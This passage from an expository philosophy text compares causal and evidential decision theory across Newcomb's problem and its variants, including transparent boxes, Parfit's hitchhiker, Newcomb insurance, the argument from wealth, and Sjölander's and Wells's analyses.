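| Take one box if it is full, both if it is empty | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both boxes if the second is full, one if it is empty | Neither | None |

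Meacham does not allow people with the last disposition to play, because the predictor cannot be right about them. For someone who takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, the predictor can make either prediction come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty.

The difficulty also disappears if we change what the predictor predicts. Suppose he fills the box if and only if he predicts that the agent would take only that box *if she saw it full*. He can then be right about all four dispositions. The best policy is to take only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, because the agent then collects $1,000 whenever the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, this policy is worth $990,010, which is $10 more than taking one box whatever she sees.

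In Meacham's version, once the agent has looked in the second box, EDT recommends taking both boxes whether it is full or empty, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. But before she looks, EDT recommends that she bind herself to taking one box whatever she sees.

She can work out in advance that she will want both boxes whether she sees a million or an empty box. Yet before looking, she prefers to take only one in either case. Taking both is better after either observation, but a policy of doing so makes her unlikely to see the million.

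CDT and EDT change their advice about the transparent boxes at different times. Before the prediction, both recommend that the agent bind herself to one-boxing. Between the prediction and the moment she looks, EDT still recommends this, but CDT recommends two-boxing. After she looks, both recommend two-boxing. Some philosophers blame the resulting losses on the agent's inability to bind herself rather than on the theory she follows.

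If the prediction was made before she was born, a causal decision theorist never had a moment when committing to one-boxing would have helped her. Meacham describes a similar case for an evidential decision theorist, who knows from the start of her life what the boxes contain. She always expects to get $1,000 more by taking both. To favour one-boxing here, we would have to rank her policies by probabilities she has never had.

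### Parfit's hitchhiker

A thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit raises the same conflict without boxes. An agent is dying of thirst in the desert and has no money with her. A driver offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He is very good at judging whether people will pay, and he leaves behind those he thinks will not. The agent cares only about her survival and her money. Nobody can force her to pay once she is in town, and she will never see the driver again.

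Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. If her policy is to pay, she has a 99% chance of surviving and paying $1,000, so the policy is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If her policy is to refuse, she survives only when the driver misjudges her, so the policy is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

While the driver is still deciding, CDT and EDT both recommend that she bind herself to pay, if she can. After they reach town, both recommend that she refuse, because she is already safe and paying would neither cause her rescue nor give her new evidence of it. If she cannot bind herself and knows in the desert that she will refuse, the driver will probably see this and leave her there. An evidential theorist who would take one box in the standard problem is now in the two-boxer's position. She agrees that people who pay do better than people who refuse,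 but still refuses.

The two theories can disagree if she has to decide at a moment in between. Suppose she faints, the driver decides, and she half wakes without knowing whether she is in his car or still on the sand. If she could fix her later choice now, EDT would have her commit to paying, because that would be evidence that he had picked her up. CDT would have her commit to refusing, because he has already decided.

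The hitchhiker's problem is simpler in one respect than the one with transparent boxes, because her policy has to cover only one situation. She chooses whether to pay only if the driver has rescued her. The driver needs to predict what she would do in town, and he can predict this correctly whether or not she is disposed to pay. But if he leaves a non-payer in the desert, nobody will see her refuse.

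### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

An evidential theorist who has several choices to make must decide how many of them to treat as evidence. Everitt and his co-authors set out the options in a formal model, in which an agent alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state, such as the contents of the box, may affect both what she observes and what she does. She assigns probabilities to her own future acts, so she can work out what she would learn about the hidden state from each one.

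Write *h* for everything she has done and observed so far, *a* for her next act, π for her policy after that, and *e* for her next observation. In all three of the theories they define, the value of an act is

Σₑ P(*e* | …) × (the utility of *e* + the value of what follows).

The theories differ in what goes in the place of the dots:

- *Action-evidential theory* uses P(*e* | *h*, *a*). The agent treats her next act as evidence.
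- *Policy-evidential theory* uses P(*e* | *h*, *a*, π). She treats all her later acts as evidence too, including what she would do in situations that may never arise.
- *Sequential causal theory* uses P(*e* | *h*, do(*a*)). The expression do(*a*) means that the act is set from outside the model, so it carries no information about what would normally have led to it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT gives the same result whether one intervenes on the next action, do(*a*), or on the agent's whole future policy. This is because an act set by intervention is no evidence about the hidden state, and later acts cannot affect earlier observations. So CDT has only one sequential extension, while EDT has two.

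All three theories also make the agent a sophisticated chooser by requiring her policy to be time consistent, so that each act is the best one available at the time, given what she will do later.

In *Newcomb with Looking*, the agent first decides whether to look inside the opaque box and then takes one box or both. The model gives the box an even chance of being full before her acts are taken into account, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. The act of looking is not evidence about the contents, but one-boxing and two-boxing are. She has six policies, with these values in dollars:

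| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Do not look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Do not look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

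The action-evidential and policy-evidential agents assign different values to the policy of looking and then taking one box whatever they see. The action-evidential agent values it at $500,000. Her decision to look gives her no evidence about what is in the box, so she expects to see a million dollars half the time. By the time she takes one box, she already knows the contents, so her choice is no longer evidence about them. The policy-evidential agent counts her later one-boxing as evidence from the start, so she expects to see a full box with a probability of 0.99 and values the policy at $990,000.

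But she cannot carry it out. Once she has seen the contents, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under policy-evidential theory, as it is under the other theories. Ex ante policy evaluation would still require her to take one box. She can get $990,000 only by not looking. The action-evidential agent also refuses to look, while the causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks and is indifferent to looking.

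Both evidential agents keep the box closed, but they disagree about how much this is worth. The action-evidential agent would pay up to $990,000 − $501,000 = $489,000 to avoid looking, and the policy-evidential agent up to $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. Suppose someone will show them the contents unless they pay $600,000. Paying would leave either agent with an expected $390,000. The policy-evidential agent pays, because she expects only $11,000 if she looks. The action-evidential agent expects $501,000 if she looks, so she looks and takes both boxes. She foresees that she will take both, but does not count this as a reason to expect an empty box.

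Everitt and colleagues give their own example of such a disagreement. Half the population carries a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor 4 units to remove any infection, or risk an illness valued at −10. If she skips the doctor, she may meet a kitten, and petting it would be pleasant but would suggest that she is infected. They value skipping the doctor and then not petting the kitten at about −4.3 under action-evidential theory and −3.5 under policy-evidential theory. The action-evidential agent therefore sees the doctor, while the policy-evidential agent stays at home because she takes her resolve not to pet kittens as a sign that she is healthy.

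This result depends on an extra choice in the model. An infected agent who meets no kitten falls ill and then makes one more choice, which affects nothing. The model gives each option a probability of one half. Policy-evidential theory also conditions on this choice, which halves the weight of the cases in which she falls ill without meeting a kitten. Without the extra choice, the value of staying at home drops to about −5.1, and both agents see the doctor. When an agent treats her whole policy as evidence, even choices that don't affect the outcome can change what she should do.

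### A bet on whether the predictor was right

So far, whenever a theory has changed its advice, either the predictor has made his prediction or the agent has learned what the predictor did. In his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which neither happens between the agent's two choices, but CDT still ranks a sequence of acts differently from the individual acts in it. Schwarz defends CDT against this case in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021).

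In *Newcomb insurance*, the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing if he expected two-boxing. After the agent chooses her boxes, but before she sees what is inside, she must bet on whether he predicted her choice correctly. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that he was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that he was wrong.

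| Plan | He predicted one-boxing | He predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the agent could choose her boxes and her bet together, as a single plan. Whatever the predictor predicted, two-boxing and betting that he was wrong pays $50 more than one-boxing and betting that he was right, and one-boxing and betting that he was wrong pays $50 more than two-boxing and betting that he was right. CDT therefore rejects both plans in which she bets that he was right.

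Now suppose she makes the choices in sequence. By the time she bets, she has chosen her boxes and is, say, 99% sure that he predicted her choice. Betting that he was right has an expected value of $24, and betting that he was wrong −$24, so CDT recommends the bet it rejected in the ranking of plans. When she chooses her boxes, she knows that she will bet this way. CDT then recommends whichever choice she thinks he probably predicted. Whether she one-boxes or two-boxes, she carries out a plan that she knows is $50 worse than another one.

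The conflict arises because CDT does not treat an act as evidence while the agent is choosing it. When she ranks plans, she holds fixed her probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing, so switching from one box to two can make a correct prediction wrong. Once she has settled on one box, she can infer that he probably predicted it. EDT has no such conflict. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing and betting that he was right is worth $123, more than any other plan, and EDT recommends each step when the time comes.

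Ahmed uses the case to challenge the dominance argument for two-boxing. That argument relies on the principle that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would leave one better off. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of acts. Since CDT violates the principle for sequences, he concludes that causal theorists have no good reason to rely on the principle for single acts.

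Schwarz replies that the two principles have different support. An agent should make the most of her situation, and she controls only her present act. She should treat her future acts like another person's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. A defector cannot bring about joint cooperation alone, so the fact that it would be better does not show that she chose badly. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb insurance cannot change both her choice of boxes and her bet in a single act.

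He admits that it is puzzling for the best plan and the best steps to differ here, since the agent's desires stay the same, she updates her beliefs in the normal way, and she expects to choose rationally later. To explain the difference, he looks for *equilibria*, states of mind in which the agent has no reason to change her mind once she takes account of what she is inclined to do. He first assumes that the predictor can foresee a firm decision or continued indecision, but not which act she will perform if she stays undecided.

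If she chooses a whole plan, the only equilibrium is to be evenly undecided between the two plans in which she bets that he was wrong. Its expected value is $75. If she chooses step by step, there are three equilibria:

- She decides to one-box, bets that he was right, and expects about $125.
- She decides to two-box, bets that he was right, and expects about $25.
- She remains undecided about the boxes, bets that he was wrong, and expects $75.

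Schwarz favours a version of CDT that recommends the best equilibrium, so his agent takes one box and bets that the predictor was right. He accepts that this differs from what CDT says about the choice between plans. The two also differ if the predictor can foresee how her indecision will end. He thinks the ranking of plans is misleading because it assumes that she controls both choices at once. That ranking would be correct if she made them at the same moment.

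Schwarz's reply explains why CDT can rank plans and steps differently. His agent expects about $125 if she chooses step by step, $50 more than if she chooses a whole plan. But the reply has an odd consequence: CDT recommends opposite bets depending on whether she makes the two choices together or a minute apart, even though she learns nothing about the boxes in that minute. Someone who thinks of a plan as a single thing that an agent chooses will find this hard to accept. Schwarz answers that the minute matters because the agent cannot yet make the bet while she is choosing her boxes.

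### The verdicts at each moment

For moments before the agent acts, the table shows the choice that each theory would recommend she commit to in advance if she could.

| Problem | Moment of judgement | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Newcomb problem | Before the prediction | One-box | One-box |
| Standard Newcomb problem | After the prediction | Two-box | One-box |
| Prediction made before her birth | Any time in her life before she learns the contents | Two-box | One-box |
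| Transparent boxes | Before the prediction | One-box | One-box |
| Transparent boxes | After the prediction, before she looks | Two-box | One-box |
| Transparent boxes | After she looks | Two-box | Two-box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | In the desert, before the driver decides | Pay | Pay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | After he decides, before she knows his decision | Refuse | Pay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | In town | Refuse | Refuse |
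| Newcomb insurance | Choosing boxes and bet together | Bet that he was wrong, undecided about the boxes | One-box, bet that he was right |
| Newcomb insurance | Choosing boxes, then bet | Bet that he was right, with one-boxing as the best equilibrium | One-box, bet that he was right |

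## Do the one-boxers' winnings show that policies are what should be judged?

CDT changes its advice about Newcomb's problem once the predictor has acted, and EDT changes its advice about the transparent boxes once the agent has seen the money. People who follow either theory's later advice tend to end up much poorer than people who take one box. One-boxers often treat this as evidence that the theory is wrong.

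### The argument from wealth

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, wrote that one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers like him with this question: if they were so smart, why weren't they rich? With a 99% accurate predictor, the taunt amounts to the following argument:

1. One-boxers leave with $990,000 on average, and two-boxers with $11,000.
2. The agent knows this before she chooses.
3. If people who choose one way can expect to end up richer than people who choose another way, and all of them want only money, then the first choice is rational and the second is not.
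4. So the agent should one-box.

In a post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz notes that this is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Two-boxers accept the first two premises and reject the third.

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the third premise can easily beg the question. If it tells a person to maximise the return she can expect given her choice, it states EDT, which a causal theorist rejects. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally.

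The argument may also count against EDT. When both boxes are transparent, followers of CDT and EDT alike take both boxes and usually get $1,000. Greene (2018) observes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that someone who takes one box whatever she sees could ask both of them why they aren't rich. An evidential theorist who uses the argument against CDT therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply here too. If the argument works in both problems, it favours ranking policies.

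### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will do well. Lewis agreed, and wrote that he and his fellow two-boxers never had a choice about the million because it was not in the box when they chose. He said that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice does not cause the reward.

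Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept this reply. He imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces that he will now leave a million only for people whose choice he expects to be irrational *according to EDT*. Let *m*₁ be the agent's probability for the million given that she takes one box, and *m*₂ her probability for it given that she takes both. The extra $1,000 is worth as much to her as a 0.001 chance of the million, so there are three possibilities:

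- If *m*₁ < *m*₂ + 0.001, EDT rejects one-boxing. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so *m*₁ is close to 1 and *m*₂ is close to 0, which contradicts the inequality.
- If *m*₁ = *m*₂ + 0.001, EDT rejects neither choice. The predictor never leaves a million, so both probabilities are close to 0 and a predictor this good leaves no room for the difference.
- If *m*₁ > *m*₂ + 0.001, EDT rejects two-boxing. The predictor then rewards two-boxing, so *m*₁ is close to 0 and *m*₂ is close to 1, which again contradicts the inequality.

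Under EDT, the predictor's new policy is impossible, because announcing a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational. Lewis called the result a standoff, since an evidential theorist can consistently deny that anyone could predictably reward irrationality in this way, while a causal theorist can consistently say that it happens in Newcomb's problem.

His proof concerns what the agent believes at the moment of choice, so it helps an evidential theorist less when the boxes are transparent. If she sees an empty box, she takes the $1,000, even though she knows that people who would have left it behind usually find a million. To justify that choice, she needs something like Lewis's own defence.

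Greene thinks people often misread the defence. Newcomb's predictor rewards *predicted one-boxing*, and would do so whether or not one-boxing was irrational. A predictor who rewarded irrationality itself would create a very different problem, as Lewis's imaginary case illustrates. Greene takes Gibbard, Harper and Lewis to claim only that the predictor rewards one-boxing and that one-boxing happens to be irrational. If so, he says, they should accept that rational people do worse in Newcomb's problem, without suggesting that the predictor is biased against rationality.

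### Varying the act or varying the theory

Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacologists. A pharmacologist varies the treatment, holds other factors fixed, and measures the effect on the disease. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, measuring the effect on the agent's winnings, but first has to choose whether to vary the agent's act or the theory the agent uses to choose.

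If an experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act cannot affect, the prediction stays the same, so two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. If she instead varies the agent's decision theory, starting before the prediction, when the agent can still adopt one, the predictor detects the difference, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing get the million. Greene also describes an experiment for evidential theorists, in which the act varies along with everything correlated with it.

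| What varies | What stays fixed | Winner with a closed opaque box | Winner with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act cannot affect | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| The act | Whatever the act gives no evidence about | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| The decision theory | Whatever the theory cannot affect | One-boxing | One-boxing |

The first and last rows both measure causal effects. Greene concludes that someone can favour one-boxing and still share the causal theorist's concern with causation, by asking about the effects of a theory.

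The results of these experiments depend on how often the predictor is right, but a decision problem describes only what the agent believes. Her confidence in the predictor isn't enough to infer her average winnings. Greene therefore supposes that the real chances match the agent's probabilities. He also supposes that she has unlimited time and ability to calculate. He calls the resulting situation an *idealized experimental resolution* of the problem, and argues that theorists already rely on one whenever they say that one-boxers tend to be richer.

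Varying the theory does not always give the same advice as EDT. In the *smoking lesion* problem, Susan enjoys smoking and believes it is correlated with cancer only because one condition tends to cause both. Neither her act nor her theory can affect whether she has the condition. If an experimenter gave her a theory on which she should not smoke, she would lose the pleasure of smoking and be no less likely to get cancer. Greene therefore thinks she should smoke, whereas on a simple reading of EDT, she should not.

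Greene also excludes predictions made before the agent was born. The agent's theory cannot have influenced such a prediction, so an experiment on that problem would measure the merits of whatever produced her, not of her theory. One-boxers still tend to be richer than two-boxers there, but Greene's argument gives her no reason to one-box, because it concerns the wealth that a theory causes, not just any wealth correlated with it.

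Greene's main reason for varying the theory is that rationality should not be a handicap. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all prevent a person from getting what she wants. He suggests that among people who don't differ in these ways, the most rational are those who do best. He was inspired by the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, and choosing at random would win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, however one justifies it.

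A two-boxer can accept the whole table and still reject this reason. In the coordination game, saying "heads" improves a person's own chances, given what other people tend to say, whereas in Newcomb's problem one-boxing loses a person $1,000, given what is in the box. Greene's experiments show what the two sides disagree about, but the choice between varying acts and varying theories rests on his view that rationality should not make anyone worse off.

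### Which rewards are fair?

People who follow a decision theory can do badly for reasons that don't count against the theory. Suppose a demon kills everyone who follows CDT. Greene compares this to a trial in which someone poisons all the patients who received a flu drug and none of those who received a placebo. The placebo group will do better, but the drug may still be an effective treatment for flu.

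He therefore requires problems to be *theory-extensional*, meaning that the conditions for rewards and punishments must not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor fills the box for anyone he expects to one-box, whether she follows EDT, a rule about policies, or a superstition.

The condition excludes a predictor who pays followers of CDT a million dollars for following CDT. If the predictor instead fills the opaque box for anyone he expects to take both boxes, the problem is fair, but it doesn't count against the one-boxers' view. Every theory then recommends taking both boxes, because doing so brings the extra $1,000 and is a sign of the million.

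Schwarz describes a harder case called *Newcomb's Revenge*. The agent can again take just an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A demon has predicted what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb problem. She left the opaque box empty if she predicted one-boxing and put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted two-boxing. Everybody should take both boxes here. If they do and the demon is right, people who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

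This case seems to satisfy Greene's condition, because the demon cares only about what people would do, not which theory leads them to do it. Schwarz thinks that the case is as fair as Newcomb's problem, and that the two are mirror images. He argues that we can't say a person would be better off as a one-boxer if we don't know which problem she is more likely to face.

Suppose that both predictors are 99% accurate and that a person will face one of the two problems:

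| Disposition in the original problem | Expected winnings in the original problem | Expected winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-boxing | $11,000 | $991,000 |

The one-boxing disposition has the higher expected value only if the probability of facing the original problem, rather than the Revenge, is above about 0.5003.

A one-boxer might respond with a stricter condition, under which rewards may depend only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem she is facing. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but the Revenge does not. The one-boxer would still have to justify the condition, though. Her objection to people losing money because of what they would choose in other problems sounds similar to a two-boxer's objection to people losing money because of how they were disposed to choose yesterday.

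She could also argue that Newcomb's Revenge is rare. A reader of Schwarz's post wrote that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, and that these situations resemble Newcomb's problem. Demons who punish trustworthiness, the reader added, are uncommon. Schwarz replied that real people care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so fewer everyday situations may resemble Newcomb's problem than the reader supposed. The argument from wealth then depends on an estimate of which predictors exist.

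The Revenge undermines the broad claim that one-boxers do better in general. It does not show that policy evaluation gives the wrong answer to someone who is certain, when she ranks policies, that she will face only the original problem. Her best policy is still to one-box.

### Ten bets on baseball

Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which causal theorists seem to end up richer than evidential theorists. His *No Regrets* (2007) defends the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and argues that EDT violates it and CDT does not. Meacham works through the case using a series of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox.

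The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. The agent must bet on one team every time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The expected values per game are:

- Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70
- Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win or lose it, but not which team will win. Meacham allows only people whose dispositions make it possible for the predictor to tell them the truth.

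| | She hears that she will win | She hears that she will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | $2 | −$1 |

Whatever she hears, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, because that bet pays $1 more in either column. CDT recommends the Yankees regardless of the announcement, because her bet cannot affect the game. Over ten games, the causal theorist can expect to win $7 and the evidential theorist to lose $7.

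According to Wells, later writers, including Ahmed and Huw Price, found a flaw in using this as an argument from wealth. EDT never recommends a bet while the agent expects it to do worse. Before the announcement, she expects Yankees bets to do better, but EDT does not yet recommend the Red Sox. After the announcement, EDT recommends the Red Sox, but by then she expects that bet to do better. Among people who hear that they will win, Red Sox bettors get $2 and Yankees bettors get $1. Among those who hear that they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2.

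That is a reasonable defence of each bet, but it closely resembles the two-boxer's. Someone who always bets on the Yankees hears good news before nine games out of ten, while someone who always bets on the Red Sox hears it before only one. The evidential theorist says that she should make the best of whatever news she has received, just as the two-boxer says to make the best of whatever the predictor has put in the box. The evidential theorist has already heard the news when she bets, though, whereas the two-boxer chooses before seeing the money.

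The causal theorist's $7 is also open to question, because it assumes, as Arntzenius acknowledged, that she has no beliefs about how she will bet. Suppose she hears that she will lose. If she is confident that she will bet on one team, she should infer that the other will win, and CDT then tells her to bet on that other team. Wells calculates that CDT favours the Yankees at this point only if her probability that they will win is above two thirds, which requires her to think it less than one third likely that she will bet on them.

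With that assumption, the case is a problem for EDT applied after each announcement, not for act evaluation in general. The policy of always betting on the Yankees is worth $7 ex ante, and a causal theorist gets that amount while judging one bet at a time. Before the series, EDT also ranks this policy first, so an evidential theorist would want to commit to it in advance. Policy evaluation agrees with CDT about baseball and with EDT about the standard Newcomb problem. So anyone who wants a theory whose followers do well in both cases has some reason to consider ranking policies.

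### Would a theory recommend itself?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested another test in 1982. Choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision, so we can ask which theory each one recommends. Meacham calls a theory *self-recommending* relative to an agent's beliefs and desires if the ways of acting it produces are among those it ranks best given those beliefs and desires.

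Some failures of the test are harmless. If an agent expects to forget something important, her theory may prefer a rule that does not rely on her later beliefs. The same goes for someone whose values will change, or who doubts that she will follow the theory. In Meacham's example, the best plan for an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar is to go and not drink, but he should stay at home if he expects to give in. Meacham therefore restricts the test to agents who update by conditioning, keep the same values, and are almost certain to follow their theory.

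Even so, both theories can fail the test. EDT fails when the boxes are transparent, because before the agent looks, it ranks a one-boxing rule above EDT. Meacham's example for CDT is Satan's Apple, in which Eve decides separately whether to eat each of infinitely many slices and is expelled from Eden if she eats infinitely many. The slices are worth 1 in total and expulsion is worth −10. If Eve follows CDT, she eats every slice and ends up with −9, yet CDT ranks a rule of stopping after 100 slices higher, since that is worth almost 1. CDT also fails in the standard Newcomb problem if the agent applies the test before the prediction, because it then ranks one-boxing policies first.

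This objection is harder to dismiss than the taunt about riches because it uses each theory's own ranking. But before the prediction, CDT ranks rules by what adopting them would cause, and afterwards it ranks acts by what they would cause, so a causal theorist can say that both rankings are right. A theory that required people to follow whatever policy ranked best before the prediction would automatically pass the test when judged from then, so passing would not show that anyone should still follow the earlier ranking.

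Passing the test does not guarantee wealth either. CDT recommends itself if the predictor acted before the agent was born, but its followers still usually leave with $1,000.

### Enforcing a theory on everyone

Greene describes his experiments in words. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds a mathematical model of a similar one. He complains that writers often claim that one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. He takes the standpoint of a policy-maker who could make the whole population follow one theory, for example through education, and who wants people to be as well off as possible on average. The score of a theory *d* is

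E(U(*d*)),

the average utility people would have if someone made all of them follow *d*.

Sjölander's model is a set of equations of a kind statisticians use to study cause and effect. Each equation determines one variable, such as whether a person smokes, from its causes and a random term that covers everything else that affects it. An agent is one combination of values for the random terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such combinations. One variable records which theory a person follows, and another records her beliefs about the population. To calculate a score, he deletes the equation that determines people's theories, gives everyone the same theory, and works out what follows.

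He compares three theories. Under EDT, a person should choose the act that goes with the highest average utility in the population. Under CDT, she should choose the act that would produce the highest average utility if everyone did it. He adds *personal decision theory*, under which she should choose the act that would be best for her in particular. Suppose smoking would be better for 60% of people and not smoking for the other 40%, and each person's utility is 1 if she does what is better for her and 0 otherwise. If everyone follows CDT with correct beliefs, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, compared with 1 if everyone follows personal decision theory.

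Sjölander proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT, under two assumptions:

- People have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise.
- A person's theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose.

The proof starts from the second assumption, which implies that a theory's score depends only on the acts it produces. Under the first assumption, personal decision theory gives each person the best act for her, so no theory can score higher. EDT and CDT each prescribe one act for everybody, and CDT picks the best such act.

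Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because a person's theory can also affect the prediction. It breaks the proof that the best policy and the best decision agree for much the same reason. With the usual sums, the score of a theory becomes

$1,000 × (share who take both boxes) + $1,000,000 × (1 − share whom the predictor expects to take both).

CDT and personal decision theory recommend two-boxing, and EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the share of people the predictor would expect to two-box if everyone followed CDT, minus the share he would expect to two-box if everyone followed EDT. CDT scores higher when Δ < 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001, and EDT scores higher when Δ > 0.001.

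Δ depends on how the predictor works. Suppose he detects signs of the theory itself, for example in people's brain activity, and is right 99% of the time whichever theory they follow. Then Δ = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the scores are $990,000 for EDT and $11,000 for CDT. Now suppose he relies only on age, sex and education. He may predict well in an ordinary population, where these are correlated with people's choices. But if a policy-maker taught everyone EDT, their ages and earlier schooling would stay the same, and so would his predictions, so Δ is 0. If he expects half the people to two-box, EDT scores $500,000 and CDT scores $501,000.

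So the predictor's record does not settle which theory a policy-maker should promote. Like Greene, Sjölander counts only a theory's effects. He also assumes that two theories that prescribe the same act for everyone lead to the same predictions, which serves much the same purpose as Greene's fairness condition.

Sjölander allows for theories that tell people to choose at random. If the predictor tends to miss a small chance of two-boxing, a theory that recommends two-boxing with a small probability can score best. Suppose someone who two-boxes with probability *p* has a probability of *p*² of being taken for a two-boxer. The best value of *p* is then 0.0005, which yields an expected 25 cents more than always one-boxing.

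The score offered in support of policy evaluation is already a form of it, since it ranks theories as if each were in force when the predictor examined people. Sjölander is right that a score for acts cannot compare theories and that any comparison of theories needs a common measure. But a two-boxer can vote for a government that teaches children to one-box and still take both boxes herself, because she need not think that the best theory to enforce is the one that identifies the rational act.

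Sjölander doesn't claim to have settled this. He writes that the right measure depends on the perspective one adopts, and he chooses the policy-maker's. His own personal decision theory illustrates how the best theory to impose on people can differ from the one that identifies the best act for each of them. He motivates it by asking why an agent would care about anything except her own utility, and under it, each person should take the box with the extra $1,000. But when Δ is above 0.001, a policy-maker should not enforce it.

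### Unequal opportunities

If one-boxers choose badly, the two-boxer still has to explain why they are richer. Wells answers that they had better opportunities. In a problem he calls *Bluecomb*, an observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes one box every month, usually for $1,000,000. Green has green eyes and takes both, usually for $1,000. Blue is richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind every time, and Green could not have done better.

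Wells thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The million is then usually available to one-boxers but not to two-boxers. The property explains why one-boxers are richer, just as eye colour explains why Blue is richer than Green.

Policy evaluation recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, because nobody can change the colour of her eyes by adopting a decision theory. But in Newcomb's problem, a person who adopts a one-boxing policy before the scan may acquire the property that the predictor is looking for. If she does, her policy gave her the better opportunity. Wells can reply that her decision still didn't, because it comes after the scan. Bluecomb shows that we can't infer rationality from wealth alone, but it leaves open whether we should credit people with opportunities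 that their policies created.

Wells does think that wealth is evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, so he looked for a case of this kind in which EDT and CDT give different advice. In *Newcomb Coin Toss*, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free gains $1,000 on average, and paying for it loses $2,000.

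Wells then adds a predictor and a light. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free. He turns it off if the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. If she is certain that the predictor is right, EDT assigns these values once she has looked:

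| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, and in that case the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. When the light is off, taking the box for free would be evidence that it certainly holds the bill. EDT therefore tells her to pay $3,000 whatever she sees. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

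The same fair coin determines what is in the box for everyone, so Wells concludes that evidential theorists are poorer here because they choose badly. An evidential theorist could object that she would do just as well if she could bind herself to taking the box for free. Wells answers that causal theorists cannot bind themselves either, and they still make money. Policy evaluation also recommends looking at the light and taking the box for free, so this argument, if it works, counts only against EDT.

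Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which evidential theorists do worse than causal theorists with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidential theorists do at least as well in each, although they typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which causal theorists have the same opportunities and end up poorer. If he is right, comparing agents with equal opportunities does not always favour two-boxers.

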